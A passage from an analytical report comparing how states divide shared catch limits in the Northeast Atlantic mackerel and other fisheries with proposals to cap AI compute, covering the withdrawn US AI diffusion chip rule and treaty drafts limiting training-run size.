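| Norway | 213,274 t | 27% |
| Faroe Islands | 175,832 t | 22% |
| EU | 166,453 t | 21% |
| Iceland | 141,370 t | 18% |
| Russia | 111,512 t | 14% |
| Greenland | 28,324 t | 4% |
| All fleets, with discards | 1,056,526 t | 135% |

No single fleet took a third of the total, so each government could present its own catch as moderate. If Iceland and Greenland had not fished at all, the others would still have exceeded the advised catch. Endorsing the scientific advice committed the states to little, because it settled only the figure to which each applied its own percentage. Since their claims added up to 152%, they would have had to announce a total of about 515,000 tonnes to keep their combined quotas within 782,000.

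The pattern held every year from 2016.

| Year | Advised maximum | Sum of declared quotas | Quotas as % of advice | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 773,842 t | 1,057,000 t | 137% | 42% |
| 2017 | 857,185 t | 1,173,000 t | 137% | 35% |
| 2018 | 550,948 t | 998,000 t | 181% | 86% |
| 2019 | 770,358 t | 864,000 t | 112% | 9% |
| 2020 | 922,064 t | 1,090,879 t | 118% | 12% |
| 2021 | 852,284 t | 1,199,103 t | 141% | 27% |
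| 2022 | 794,920 t | 1,188,227 t | 149% | 32% |
| 2023 | 782,066 t | 1,188,265 t | 152% | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,386 t | 990,582 t | 134% | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 t | 760,714 t | 132% | 31% (expected) |

The excess was largest in 2018, when the advice fell by 36% and the quotas by only 15%. According to ICES, catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39% since 2010.

By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen to about 2.74 million tonnes. That was below the critical limit of 3.07 million, the lowest level known to have produced good numbers of young fish, and far below the 4.12 million at which ICES starts to advise lighter fishing. Overfishing contributed to the decline, but fewer young mackerel had also been joining the stock since 2017. ICES advised catching at most 174,357 tonnes in 2026, 77% less than the expected catch.

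### The agreement of December 2025

The crisis led to a wider but incomplete agreement. Norway, the Faroes and Britain had already reached a deal in June 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). FiskerForum reported that Iceland joined them in December 2025, under its first international agreement on this stock. The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) lists two shares for each party, one before and one after the four trade quota among themselves.

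| Party | Share before transfers | Share after transfers | Quota for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,348 t |
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,939 t |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,881 t |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,396 t |
| Together | 79.45% | 79.45% | 237,564 t |

The transfers are mostly made in exchange for access. Norway and the Faroes give up fish for access to British waters, whereas tuna fleets pay dollars for similar access around the Pacific islands. Iceland gives up two percentage points for access to Norwegian and Faroese waters, and may catch up to 60% of its mackerel in Norway's EEZ. A state with plenty of mackerel in its own waters would hardly need that access, so Iceland's original case for entering the fishery has probably weakened.

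A state that fishes for long enough without an agreement builds the catch history it once lacked, and Iceland has now done so. It took 14% of the total catch between 2014 and 2023, close to the 12.5% it was granted. The four parties published no formula, so nobody can say how much this record counted. They did state that better data on where the fish live are needed "to establish a basis for quota shares", which leaves zonal attachment for future talks.

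The EU and Greenland stayed out of the agreement. Europêche, in *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025), protested that the EU was following the scientists' advice while the others were not. According to World Fishing, it also complained that the four parties' 79.45% share left too little for the EU. If the EU kept its 49.3% from 2014, less the 27.8% that its trade deal with Britain assigns to the British fleet, it would claim about 21.5%, which is more than the 20.55% the four left for the EU, Greenland and Russia together. The party with the longest history was now outside the agreement and objecting to a division made by others, as Iceland had been in 2014.

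The signatories can reply that they reduced their own claims. The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) puts the reduction at 9.23% of the total, on top of 10.25% under the earlier deals. Norway's claim fell from 35% in 2021 to 28%, and the Faroese claim from 19.6% to 13%. The signatories also said they still wanted the EU and Greenland to join.

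### A total from the scientists' table

The four set the total for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes, 71% above the scientific advice. Their own quotas alone were 36% above the advised catch for all fleets. The EU had asked NEAFC's members to follow the advice, but most refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*.

The Faroese government maintained that the figure followed an ICES principle, as WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reported. It did come from ICES's table of options, where it appears as the result of the usual rule for a stock below its target:

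fishing rate = sustainable rate × (stock ÷ 4.12 million tonnes)

ICES did not recommend a catch of 299,010 tonnes. Because the stock was below the critical limit, a stricter test applied, which required at least an even chance of recovery above that limit by 2027. ICES estimated a 57% chance that the stock would remain below the limit with this catch, modestly above the 50% the test allowed. Even a complete halt to fishing would have left a 39% chance. But the 57% estimate assumed that all fleets together would catch 299,010 tonnes.

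They did not keep to it. Russia set itself a limit of 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). That is 22.6% of the four parties' total. Added to their own 79.45%, it makes 102%, without counting any catch by the EU or Greenland. In August a NEAFC measure capped Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members from refuelling vessels that exceeded the cap or taking fish from them. The scientists expect the 2026 catch to be about 400,000 tonnes, Sørensen (2026) writes in *Biologer anbefaler et væsentligt større makrelfiskeri i 2027*. That is more than twice the advice, but little more than half the 2025 catch.

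### The advice for 2027

On 30 September 2026 ICES doubled its advised catch, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. It now estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical limit. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) notes that the advised catch is still 11% below the 2026 catch, and quotes the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation group, which says the stock has declined by 72% since 2016.

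*Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) quotes Ian Gatt, who chairs a group of Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, as saying the improvement "vindicates" the total that the four had set. But in 2025 ICES forecast a 2026 stock of 2.78 million tonnes even if nobody fished that year, so no choice of total could have produced the jump to 3.2 million. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (Havforskningsinstituttet, 2026), from Norway's marine research institute, attributes the improvement to the sharp cut in catches and a fair number of two-year-old fish. It also puts the risk that the stock will be below the limit again in 2028 at 33%, even if the states follow the advice.

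The four-party arrangement runs to the end of 2028 and then continues unless a party gives a year's notice. Greenland has moved closer to the group, joining the four in requesting ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules*, which would test rules for limited fishing while the stock recovers. The EU did not join the request. If the states adopt the advised total for 2027 and the four keep their 79.45%, about 72,500 tonnes will remain for the EU, Greenland and Russia. If Russia also kept its 2026 quota, about 5,000 tonnes would be left for the EU and Greenland.

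## Do fights over shares delay or raise the total?

In 2023 the coastal states accepted the scientists' total for mackerel and then set themselves quotas worth 152% of it. Members of the Indian Ocean's tuna commission did almost the reverse in 2026, when they made the sum of their national yellowfin limits the total. The cases so far show four ways in which a catch limit can suffer while states argue over shares:

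- No total: the states cannot agree on a common limit, or they suspend the one they have.
- Raised total: they agree on a limit but set it high enough to fit their claims.
- Undivided total: they agree on a limit without fully dividing it, and then catch more than it allows.
- Objectors outside: they divide the limit, but some states exempt themselves or stay out of the agreement.

| Case | Outcome | What happened |
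|---|---|---|
| Antarctic whaling, 1960–62 | No total | Limit suspended for two seasons |
| Indian Ocean yellowfin, 2012–2020 | No total | Quotas due by 2012; the cuts of 2016 had no overall limit |
| Indian Ocean yellowfin, 2021 measure | Objectors outside | 2024 catch 22% above the total |
| Indian Ocean yellowfin, 2026 measure | Raised total, objectors outside | Total 4% above the estimated sustainable yield |
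| Atlantic yellowfin, since 2012 | Undivided total | Recent catches about 28% above it |
| Atlantic bigeye, 2016–17 | Undivided in part | Catches about a fifth above it |
| Mackerel, 2016–2025 | Undivided total | Catches 9% to 86% above the advice |
| South Pacific albacore, 2025–26 | Undivided total | Limit applies from 2027 |
| Northwest Atlantic, 1980s–1990s | Objectors outside | About ten objections a year |
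| South Atlantic swordfish | None of the four | Coastal states gained shares of an almost unchanged total |
| Pacific purse-seine days | None of the four | Coastal states divided the days themselves |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The 2016 Indian Ocean plan made large fleets cut their catch but left smaller ones free to grow. The 2026 yellowfin measure fits two categories, because members raised the total and three states still objected.

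The mackerel states accepted a common total in 2023 but did not agree how to divide it, so mackerel does not belong under "no total", even though the talks often failed. When some of the states did agree on shares, in 2014 and again for 2026, they set a total above the scientific advice and left other states out. Albacore is the least certain placing, because nobody can know before 2027 whether the fleets will exceed their new limit.

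A total catch limit can work without being divided into shares. In 1958–59 the whaling fleets raced for a single limit and overshot it by only 2%, because a committee announced a closing date for everyone. *Fishing for Principles* (2024), a study of the fairness of quota rules, also says that fishing races need not cause overfishing if the total is sustainable and all fishing stops once the fleets have caught it, but Atlantic yellowfin has no closing date.

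In most of these cases, the failure to agree on shares did more to let catches exceed the total than to raise the total itself. The Indian Ocean total for 2026 was 4% too high, whereas catches of Atlantic yellowfin have been 28% above a total that members never divided. The mackerel total for 2026 is an exception, at 71% above the advice. But following the advice would have meant cutting the catch by 77% in one year, which governments would probably have resisted whatever their shares.

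### Other explanations

The same outcomes could have other causes. Where a commission decides by consensus, one member can block a measure for any reason. *Consensus decision-making in CCAMLR* describes a dispute in the Antarctic marine commission that was not about national shares. In 2018 Russia refused to support five other members' plan for research fishing of toothfish, because their vessels used different gear. The commission's scientists routinely correct for such differences, and the plan had met all its research goals in previous years, but the members could not agree without Russia.

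However, a consensus requirement cannot explain most of the cases in the table. The whaling commission and the Indian Ocean commission could adopt limits by vote, but their members then objected or voted for a total that was too high. In the Pacific, the consensus requirement now protects the lower albacore limit. The voting rule seems to have more effect on how a limit fails, by veto or by opt-out, than on whether it fails.

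Scientific uncertainty is a better explanation for whaling, where Dutch scientists disputed every sign of decline. It doesn't explain the mackerel catches, because the governments accepted the scientists' figure and then exceeded it. It also explains little about the 2026 yellowfin total, since members asked what it would do to the stock only after voting for it.

Investment gives a fleet reason to resist any cut, even one that leaves its share unchanged. The swordfish case supports this explanation, since the largest concession came from Japan, which was leaving much of its quota unused. But a dispute over shares can also cause investment, as it did with the Soviet whaling fleet, so the two explanations overlap.

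Governments may set total catches above scientific advice because they prefer catch now to catch later, and this explanation is the hardest to separate from a dispute over shares. A minister who wants a larger share and one who wants more fish before the next election will both ask for a bigger quota. States whose shares are already fixed provide a test, because they can gain fish only through a higher total. If they still set totals above the advice, a dispute over shares cannot be the main reason.

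### Fisheries with settled shares

A fair comparison would need a fishery in which several states have settled their shares and do not expect to reopen them. The fishery should otherwise resemble the disputed ones, with large fleets, uncertain science and impatient governments.

The European Union comes closest. Its members extended their zones to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and agreed on shares in 1983, based mainly on catches from 1973 to 1978, with extra fish for some communities that depended on fishing. The shares have barely changed since, so when ministers meet behind closed doors, they negotiate only the total for each stock.

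Ministers have often set the total catch limit too high. Allard and Bergman (2025), in *Fishing quotas and decision-making in the EU*, cite a study of 11 stocks between 1987 and 2011 in which 68% of the totals were above the scientific advice, and the average excess was 33%. Mackerel catches, with no agreed shares, have exceeded the advice by an average of 39% since 2010. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one measures totals and the other catches, but fixed shares clearly did not make ministers follow the scientific advice.

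Allard and Bergman also estimated which governments push for high totals. They compared totals with scientific advice for 165 combinations of species and fishing zone from 2001 to 2020, and assumed that a country's influence over each total is proportional to its share. If totals tend to be high where Spain has a large share, for example, they infer that Spain wants high totals. Ireland, Portugal and Spain appeared to want catches above the advice, and Germany catches below it. The assumption about influence may be wrong, since a country with a small share can still bargain hard. But the results suggest that governments differ in how much they want to catch now, even when none of them can gain a larger percentage.

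The ratio of totals to advice also fell over those 20 years. Fixed shares may have helped, because they weaken the incentive to demand more. A country with a fixed 20% share has to persuade the others to raise the total by 1,000 tonnes to gain 200 tonnes. In the mackerel fishery, a government could add 1,000 tonnes to its own quota. However, the EU also made its totals legally binding in 2014 and set a goal of sustainable fishing by 2020, so the improvement has several possible causes.

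Even the EU has some disputes over shares. The percentages have stayed the same since the 1970s, even though the fish have moved. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Fish quota allocations out of date*, the United Kingdom was allocated less than 1% of the North Sea hake catch although more than 28% of the fish were in its waters. As a result, British boats discarded large amounts of hake.

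In 2010 Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, in *Failing the high seas*, gave the southern bluefin tuna commission 0% for the condition of its stock, the lowest score of any commission they assessed. The following year its members adopted a rule for setting the total catch and fixed percentages for dividing it. By 2022 researchers were citing the stock as an example of successful rebuilding. Because the members adopted the rule and the percentages together, we can't tell from the recovery which mattered more.

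Governments also sometimes cut the total while shares are still in dispute. The whaling commission made its largest proportional cut of the period in 1965, during a quarrel over shares, and the Pacific commission adopted its albacore rule without settling any shares. These comparisons suggest that governments would often set totals too high even if they agreed on shares. A dispute adds to the excess, mainly by giving each state a way to exceed the total on its own.

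### Evidence from many commissions

Comparing many commissions should give a more general answer. Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly scored 18 of them on how well their written rules met 26 criteria, and 14 of them on the condition of their stocks. The average score for rules was 57%, and the weakest area was allocation, at 43%. Of the 48 stocks assessed, 32 were depleted or being overfished.

Commissions with better rules tended to have somewhat healthier stocks (a correlation of 0.45), but the link was not statistically significant. That is weak evidence against a connection, because with only 14 commissions a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to pass the usual test. The study could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

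Gabrielle Carmine of Georgetown University and her colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with 16 commissions and 100 indicators. Georgetown University's *High Seas at Risk* reports an average score of 46 out of 100, and either no relationship or a weak inverse one between a commission's score and the state of its fish. On average, 56% of the target stocks were overexploited or had collapsed. Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025) adds that five individual practices were associated with better results, including cutting the allowable catch after overfishing. That fits the idea that results depend on whether members can agree on a cut when they need one. But the overall scores combine allocation with transparency, bycatch and other factors, so they cannot show how much disputes over shares contribute to overfishing.

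A direct comparison of divided and undivided stocks could also mislead, because stocks may already be depleted when states divide them. When Seto and colleagues compared the five tuna commissions, they found that in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, the catch that members had allocated was worth more per tonne than the rest. They suggest that high prices may lead to depletion, which then forces states to divide what is left, or that depletion may itself raise prices. Divided stocks could therefore be in worse condition than undivided ones even if dividing them helps.

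The OECD's 2009 review compared seven fisheries commissions with systems for sharing water and greenhouse gas emissions, and found that water and emissions agreements usually set the cap separately from the shares. Fisheries commissions mostly negotiate in tonnes, so members can give one state a larger quota by raising the total. In 2002, for example, the Atlantic commission gave bluefin quotas to Libya and Morocco, which had rejected earlier ones, and set a total well above the scientific advice. The commission's membership had doubled since 1995, entirely through developing countries joining, and existing members generally kept their quotas. The review was meant to describe such arrangements, not judge them, and it did not estimate how much overfishing they caused.

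Members can also avoid a dispute by exempting some states from the limit. Haas, Azmi and Hanich (2023) searched 514 binding measures from 13 commissions for open-ended exemptions that apply only to developing states (*The unintended consequences of exemptions in conservation and management measures*). They found 13, with seven in the western and central Pacific, four in the Atlantic and two in the eastern Pacific. Some are narrow, such as those for sharks caught for local consumption, but others let small island states expand their fleets with no stated ceiling.

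The exemption could harm a stock if foreign owners charter or reflag their vessels to benefit from it, though small domestic fleets alone might never use it enough to do so. Haas and colleagues did not measure how much extra catch this causes, and most of the western Pacific's tuna stocks were healthy when they wrote. Their count also leaves out opt-outs, because every member can use them. It therefore shows no exemptions for the Indian Ocean commission, although six of its members announced that they were opting out of the 2021 yellowfin plan.

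*Fishing for Principles* used theories of distributive justice to assess eight criteria for dividing fish. It judged environmental stewardship and economic dependence the fairest, but found that commissions most often use catch history and zonal attachment. The author hopes that agreement on fair criteria would prevent future conflicts, but the study is one political theorist's assessment and doesn't test whether fairer shares lead to lower totals. States that benefit from catch history would also need a reason to give it up.

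### What made agreement easier

The clearest example of giving states such a reason comes from North Pacific fur seals, which breed on a few islands and feed far out at sea. Around 1900 the United States and Russia held the most important islands, where hunters could select young males and spare the females. Canadian and Japanese crews shot seals in open water, killing many females and losing many of the carcasses.

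In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, signed a convention that banned commercial sealing at sea. The United States and Russia each promised 15% of the skins they took on their islands to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan, which had a small breeding island of its own, promised the other three 10% each. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance.

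The side payments gave the states that stopped hunting a stake in the herd's recovery. Canada and Japan each received 1,500 skins if American hunters took 10,000 in a year, and 7,500 if they took 50,000. The American herd grew from roughly 200,000 animals to well over a million before Japan left the convention in 1941. The island owners could spare these skins because hunting on land wasted fewer seals than hunting at sea. They also controlled the breeding grounds, and few other states were hunting at sea. A fishery with dozens of members and no cheaper way to catch the fish would have less to offer those who stopped fishing.

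The OECD review gives another reason why such bargains are rare. People tend to value what they already hold above an uncertain gain, even when the gain is worth more on average. So a government may refuse to give up quota today for a healthier stock later. Cash or a guaranteed share of the harvest can make the gain more certain.

**Phased transfers** reduce the immediate loss. In 2019 the European Union proposed that flag states in the Indian Ocean keep credit for 90% of their past catch in coastal states' waters and hand over the other 10% over a decade. Coastal states wanted all of the credit, and members adopted neither plan. Haas and colleagues suggest giving a developing state its full share at the start and letting it lend part of it to a distant-water fleet while it builds its own. Phasing has had mixed results so far, since Oman objected to its yellowfin cuts despite receiving a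 transition to 2031.

**Small reserves** have been easier to agree on because they take little from established fleets. The southern bluefin commission set aside 900 tonnes for non-members in 2003 and offered 800 of them to Indonesia. Atlantic bigeye has a reserve of 8% for states with small catches. The OECD review suggests leasing unused reserves to existing members, which would address the complaint that reserves leave fish uncaught. If newcomers outgrow a reserve, it only postpones the dispute. Small harvesters of Atlantic yellowfin would already have outgrown theirs under the European proposal.

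**Tradable shares** let a newcomer pay for its entry. Japan's purchases of whaling fleets worked this way, and FAO's *Rights-based management in international tuna fisheries* (2013) recommends transferable rights to make room for new members and developing coastal states. *International Fisheries Law and the Transferability of Quota* proposes making trading fairer to latecomers in the eastern Pacific by first giving some free capacity to coastal states that have not yet developed a tuna fishery. States would then have to buy capacity before expanding their fleets.

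Trading also works only if the total is firm. Pacific island states can sell fishing days at a high price because the days are scarce. Haas and colleagues warn that broad exemptions undermine that scarcity. A fleet that can fish outside the limit for free has little reason to buy a share of it.

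## Compute limits by country: the American chip rule and treaty proposals

States have never negotiated shares of computing power, but the United States tried to assign them in January 2025, when it published a rule capping most countries' imports of advanced AI chips. It abandoned the rule four months later, before exporters had to comply. Researchers and campaign groups have also drafted treaties to limit AI training worldwide. Most drafts limit the size of each training run, which seems at first to leave states nothing to divide.

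### Why limit compute?

Training an AI model takes a vast number of calculations, or compute, on specialised chips, and models have generally become more capable as developers used more of it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most would use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but developers set its compute budget in advance, so a regulator can apply a compute limit before training starts.

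Large training runs also depend on hardware that few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

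Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centres in H100s, using that Nvidia chip as a common unit. They conclude that inspectors could still find most sites with 10,000 H100s, mainly by satellite, unless the owner was hiding them. The difficulty rises quickly for smaller sites, and a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because the link between the two is an observed pattern that changes as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need about an eightieth as much after four years, so a fixed limit would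 allow increasingly capable models.

Experts also disagree about whether a limit should count only the main training run or also later refinement and the compute used to run the finished model. This choice affects what the limit allows, as the choice of the blue whale unit did in whaling.

### A chip ceiling for each country

The American rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI diffusion rule. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. It extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world and then sorted countries into three groups:

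- **Partners.** Companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, France and Germany, could generally obtain chips without a licence if they accepted conditions on resale and use.
- **Countries of concern.** The bureau kept its strict controls on China, Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes, and would normally refuse a licence.
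- **Everyone else.** Each country in this middle group had a ceiling for 2025 to 2027.

The bureau set that ceiling at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the figures it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit figures, which gives it a TPP of 15,824:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

The ceiling covered the whole three years, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting toward it. The bureau counted only exports from January 2025, so chips that countries already had did not count.

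Every country in the middle group had the same ceiling. India, with about 1.45 billion people, could have imported one H100 for every 29,000 people, and the Maldives, with about half a million, one for every ten people. In fisheries terms these were equal shares, set without regard to past use, population or need. But the ceilings did not divide up a fixed total, because the bureau set no worldwide limit and put no ceiling on the United States or its partners.

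#### Ways to get more

A country could obtain more chips in several ways. The table converts the bureau's limits into H100s.

| Route | Limit | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country | 50,000 |
| Security assurances from the government | Up to twice the country's ceiling | 100,000 |
| Small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
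| A company with "national" approval, early 2025 | 633 million TPP per country | 40,000 |
| A company with "national" approval, 2027 | 5,064 million TPP per country | 320,000 |

The company quotas mattered most. A data-centre company from a middle-group country could apply for approval by meeting security standards and disclosing its business ties, including any to governments or militaries in countries of concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that an approved company's chips did not count against the country's ceiling. A country with two approved companies could have reached about 690,000 H100s by 2027, almost fourteen times its own ceiling, so its real limit depended largely on how many companies Washington approved.

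The bureau set the company quotas to keep each company about twelve months behind the chip clusters that the bureau expected developers to need for the most advanced models. It wanted to keep the largest clusters in the United States and partner countries and to stop chips from reaching China, not to limit the world's computing power.

The American rule did not count small orders toward a country's ceiling, which left a gap much like the one for small fleets in the Indian Ocean's yellowfin limits. Ten buyers that each took 1,700 chips a year for three years would have brought in 51,000 exempt chips, as many as the national ceiling allowed.

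#### Where American firms could build

The bureau also limited where companies from partner countries could put their chips. To build data centres in the middle group under a single general approval, each had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in partner countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

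An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 of them at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, which is still more than the country's own ceiling. A company with 20,000 chips could have put only 1,400 in any one of them, so the percentages gave the most room to expand abroad to the firms that already had the most computing power.

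The bureau thus needed its own version of a catch attribution rule. If a foreign company without special approval bought chips for a data centre in Brazil, the chips counted against Brazil's ceiling. Once the company had approval, its chips counted against its own quota instead. Brazil could therefore host far more computing power than its ceiling, but foreign companies would own and control much of it.

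The United States set these quotas without negotiation. It could do so because its law also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology. A country that disliked its ceiling had no vote and no right to object. It could only lobby the American government, offer security assurances or look for chips elsewhere.

### Objections and withdrawal

Before the rule was published, the American technology industry warned that it would disrupt and harm American companies, according to the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). The industry objected more to lost business than to unfairness between countries.

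Governments in the middle group objected to their status. The rule split the European Union's single market by treating ten of the 27 member states as partners but not the other 17. On the day of the announcement, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on selected member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. This argument supported moving more EU countries into the partner group, but it would not have helped India or Brazil.

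In May 2025, just before exporters had to start complying, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The episode shows that the ceilings were unpopular, but because exporters never had to comply with them, we can't tell whether exports would have stayed within them.

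Some of the wording remained after the policy ended. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes American trade regulations, checked its copy on 26 August 2026, and that copy still included instructions for exporters selling to a country with a "per-country TPP allocation".

In practice, the United States went back to licensing chip exports by destination, without national ceilings. The main change in 2026 came in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider licences case by case for sales to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, subject to conditions. The conditions are partly meant to keep the destination's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The United States therefore still compares countries' computing power, but it no longer sets the same ceiling for more than a hundred countries.

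### A limit on each training run

The treaty drafts mostly use a per-run threshold instead, which limits the compute of any single training run and is the same for every state. A national compute quota limits the total AI compute or AI chips that one state may hold or use. The threshold is like a minimum size for whales, which applied to every fleet, while the quota is like a share of the catch.

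*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), one of the earliest drafts, would ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, propose the same limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten later list that ceiling as a ban, however. They also report limits of 10²⁷, a thousand times Miotti's 2023 figure, in two other proposals from 2025: *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

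The last column below shows how long 50,000 H100s, the middle-group ceiling, would take to complete the largest permitted run. It assumes about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a figure derived from Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

| Draft | Largest run allowed | Oversight begins at | Time on 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 5.6 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 5.6 hours |
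| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | 2.3 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 230 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 230 days |

A state with 50,000 H100s could complete nearly 1,600 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year, and a state with a million could complete twenty times as many. A per-run threshold would not limit either state's number of runs or total compute. Nobody would have to decide how much compute each state may have, because the states would not share a common total.

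A national quota limits a state's total compute but allows the state to concentrate it on one very large model. Under the American ceiling, a middle-group country could have used all 50,000 chips for a single training run and reached the highest limit in the table after about 230 days. A per-run threshold prevents very large models but lets a rich state train, test and run as many smaller ones as it can afford.

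The arms treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for numerical limits include limits on individual tests or ships and limits on national totals. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep each underground nuclear test below 150 kilotons, without limiting the number of tests. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the size of each new battleship, to 35,000 tons, and the total tonnage of each navy's battleships: 525,000 for Britain and for the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The countries still had to agree on national totals because a navy limited only in the size of its ships could have built more of them.

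Lower thresholds are harder to enforce because a hidden site can reach them with fewer chips or in less time. On the same assumptions, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 28 hours for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a container with 100 would need about four months. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the larger site more than three years. Scher and colleagues would therefore place every group of more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would instead limit the speed of each computing cluster to that of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively. Both proposals would again set an equal limit for each cluster without limiting how many clusters a state has.

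### How questions of shares return

An equal threshold would leave states nothing to divide only if it applied to every training run and the states started with similar chips and models. None of the drafts meets these conditions.

#### Exemptions

Scher and colleagues propose letting a technical body approve training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could veto any exemption. Suppose Arden and Corra, two of the invented states from the first section, each want to train a medical model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the council vetoes Corra's exemption but not Arden's, the two states have different limits, whatever the treaty's general rule is. If the council also allows only ten exemptions a year, states will compete for shares of a fixed total.

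The voting rule would determine which council members could block an exemption. In another version of the training article, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, an exemption requires a two-thirds majority of the council. If the council had two members, each would have a veto under either version. With nine members, the two-thirds rule would let six approve an exemption over the objections of the other three, so a state without a powerful patron would have more ways to find support.

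#### Licences

A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The United States and China would therefore need each other's consent for their own runs of this size. A third state would need consent from both, but would have no inspectors of its own who could withhold approval from them. The website's version is easier on applicants because a run can go ahead if the international authority doesn't answer within 30 days, although the authority may extend that period repeatedly, subject to appeal.

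Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest building licences into the chips. Each chip would have a budget of operations and, after using it up, would stop or slow down sharply until an authority renewed the licence. This would turn a rule about runs into a limit on total compute, and the authority would have to decide the size of each budget. If every chip received the same budget, a state's total would be proportional to the number of chips it already owned, which would be grandfathering, even if unintended. Giving states with few chips a larger budget for each chip would avoid this, but states would then need to agree on a formula.

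#### Models and factories that already exist

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models and train them further by up to 10²³ FLOP. A state that had no such model when the treaty took effect could not train one. They make this exception because developers have published many of the models for anyone to download, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. Publication also makes the advantage of early developers smaller than that of fishing quota holders, since a latecomer can use a published model without taking it from anyone. But the owners of unpublished models would still have an advantage, because no newcomer could legally build an equivalent.

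Miotti's 2023 draft has no such exception. It would ban developing, possessing or using models above the threshold, so the states whose companies had trained the largest models would lose the most. That is fairer to latecomers, but it gives the states whose consent matters most a strong reason to refuse.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would normally let members buy chips from one another, with the technical body tracking each sale, but a member could buy chipmaking machines only if every member of the executive council agreed. A state without a chip industry could therefore buy more computing power, but could not build its own industry without American and Chinese consent. States outside the treaty would get neither chips nor machines. The Fish Stocks Agreement gives states a similar reason to join fisheries commissions.

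#### A joint project

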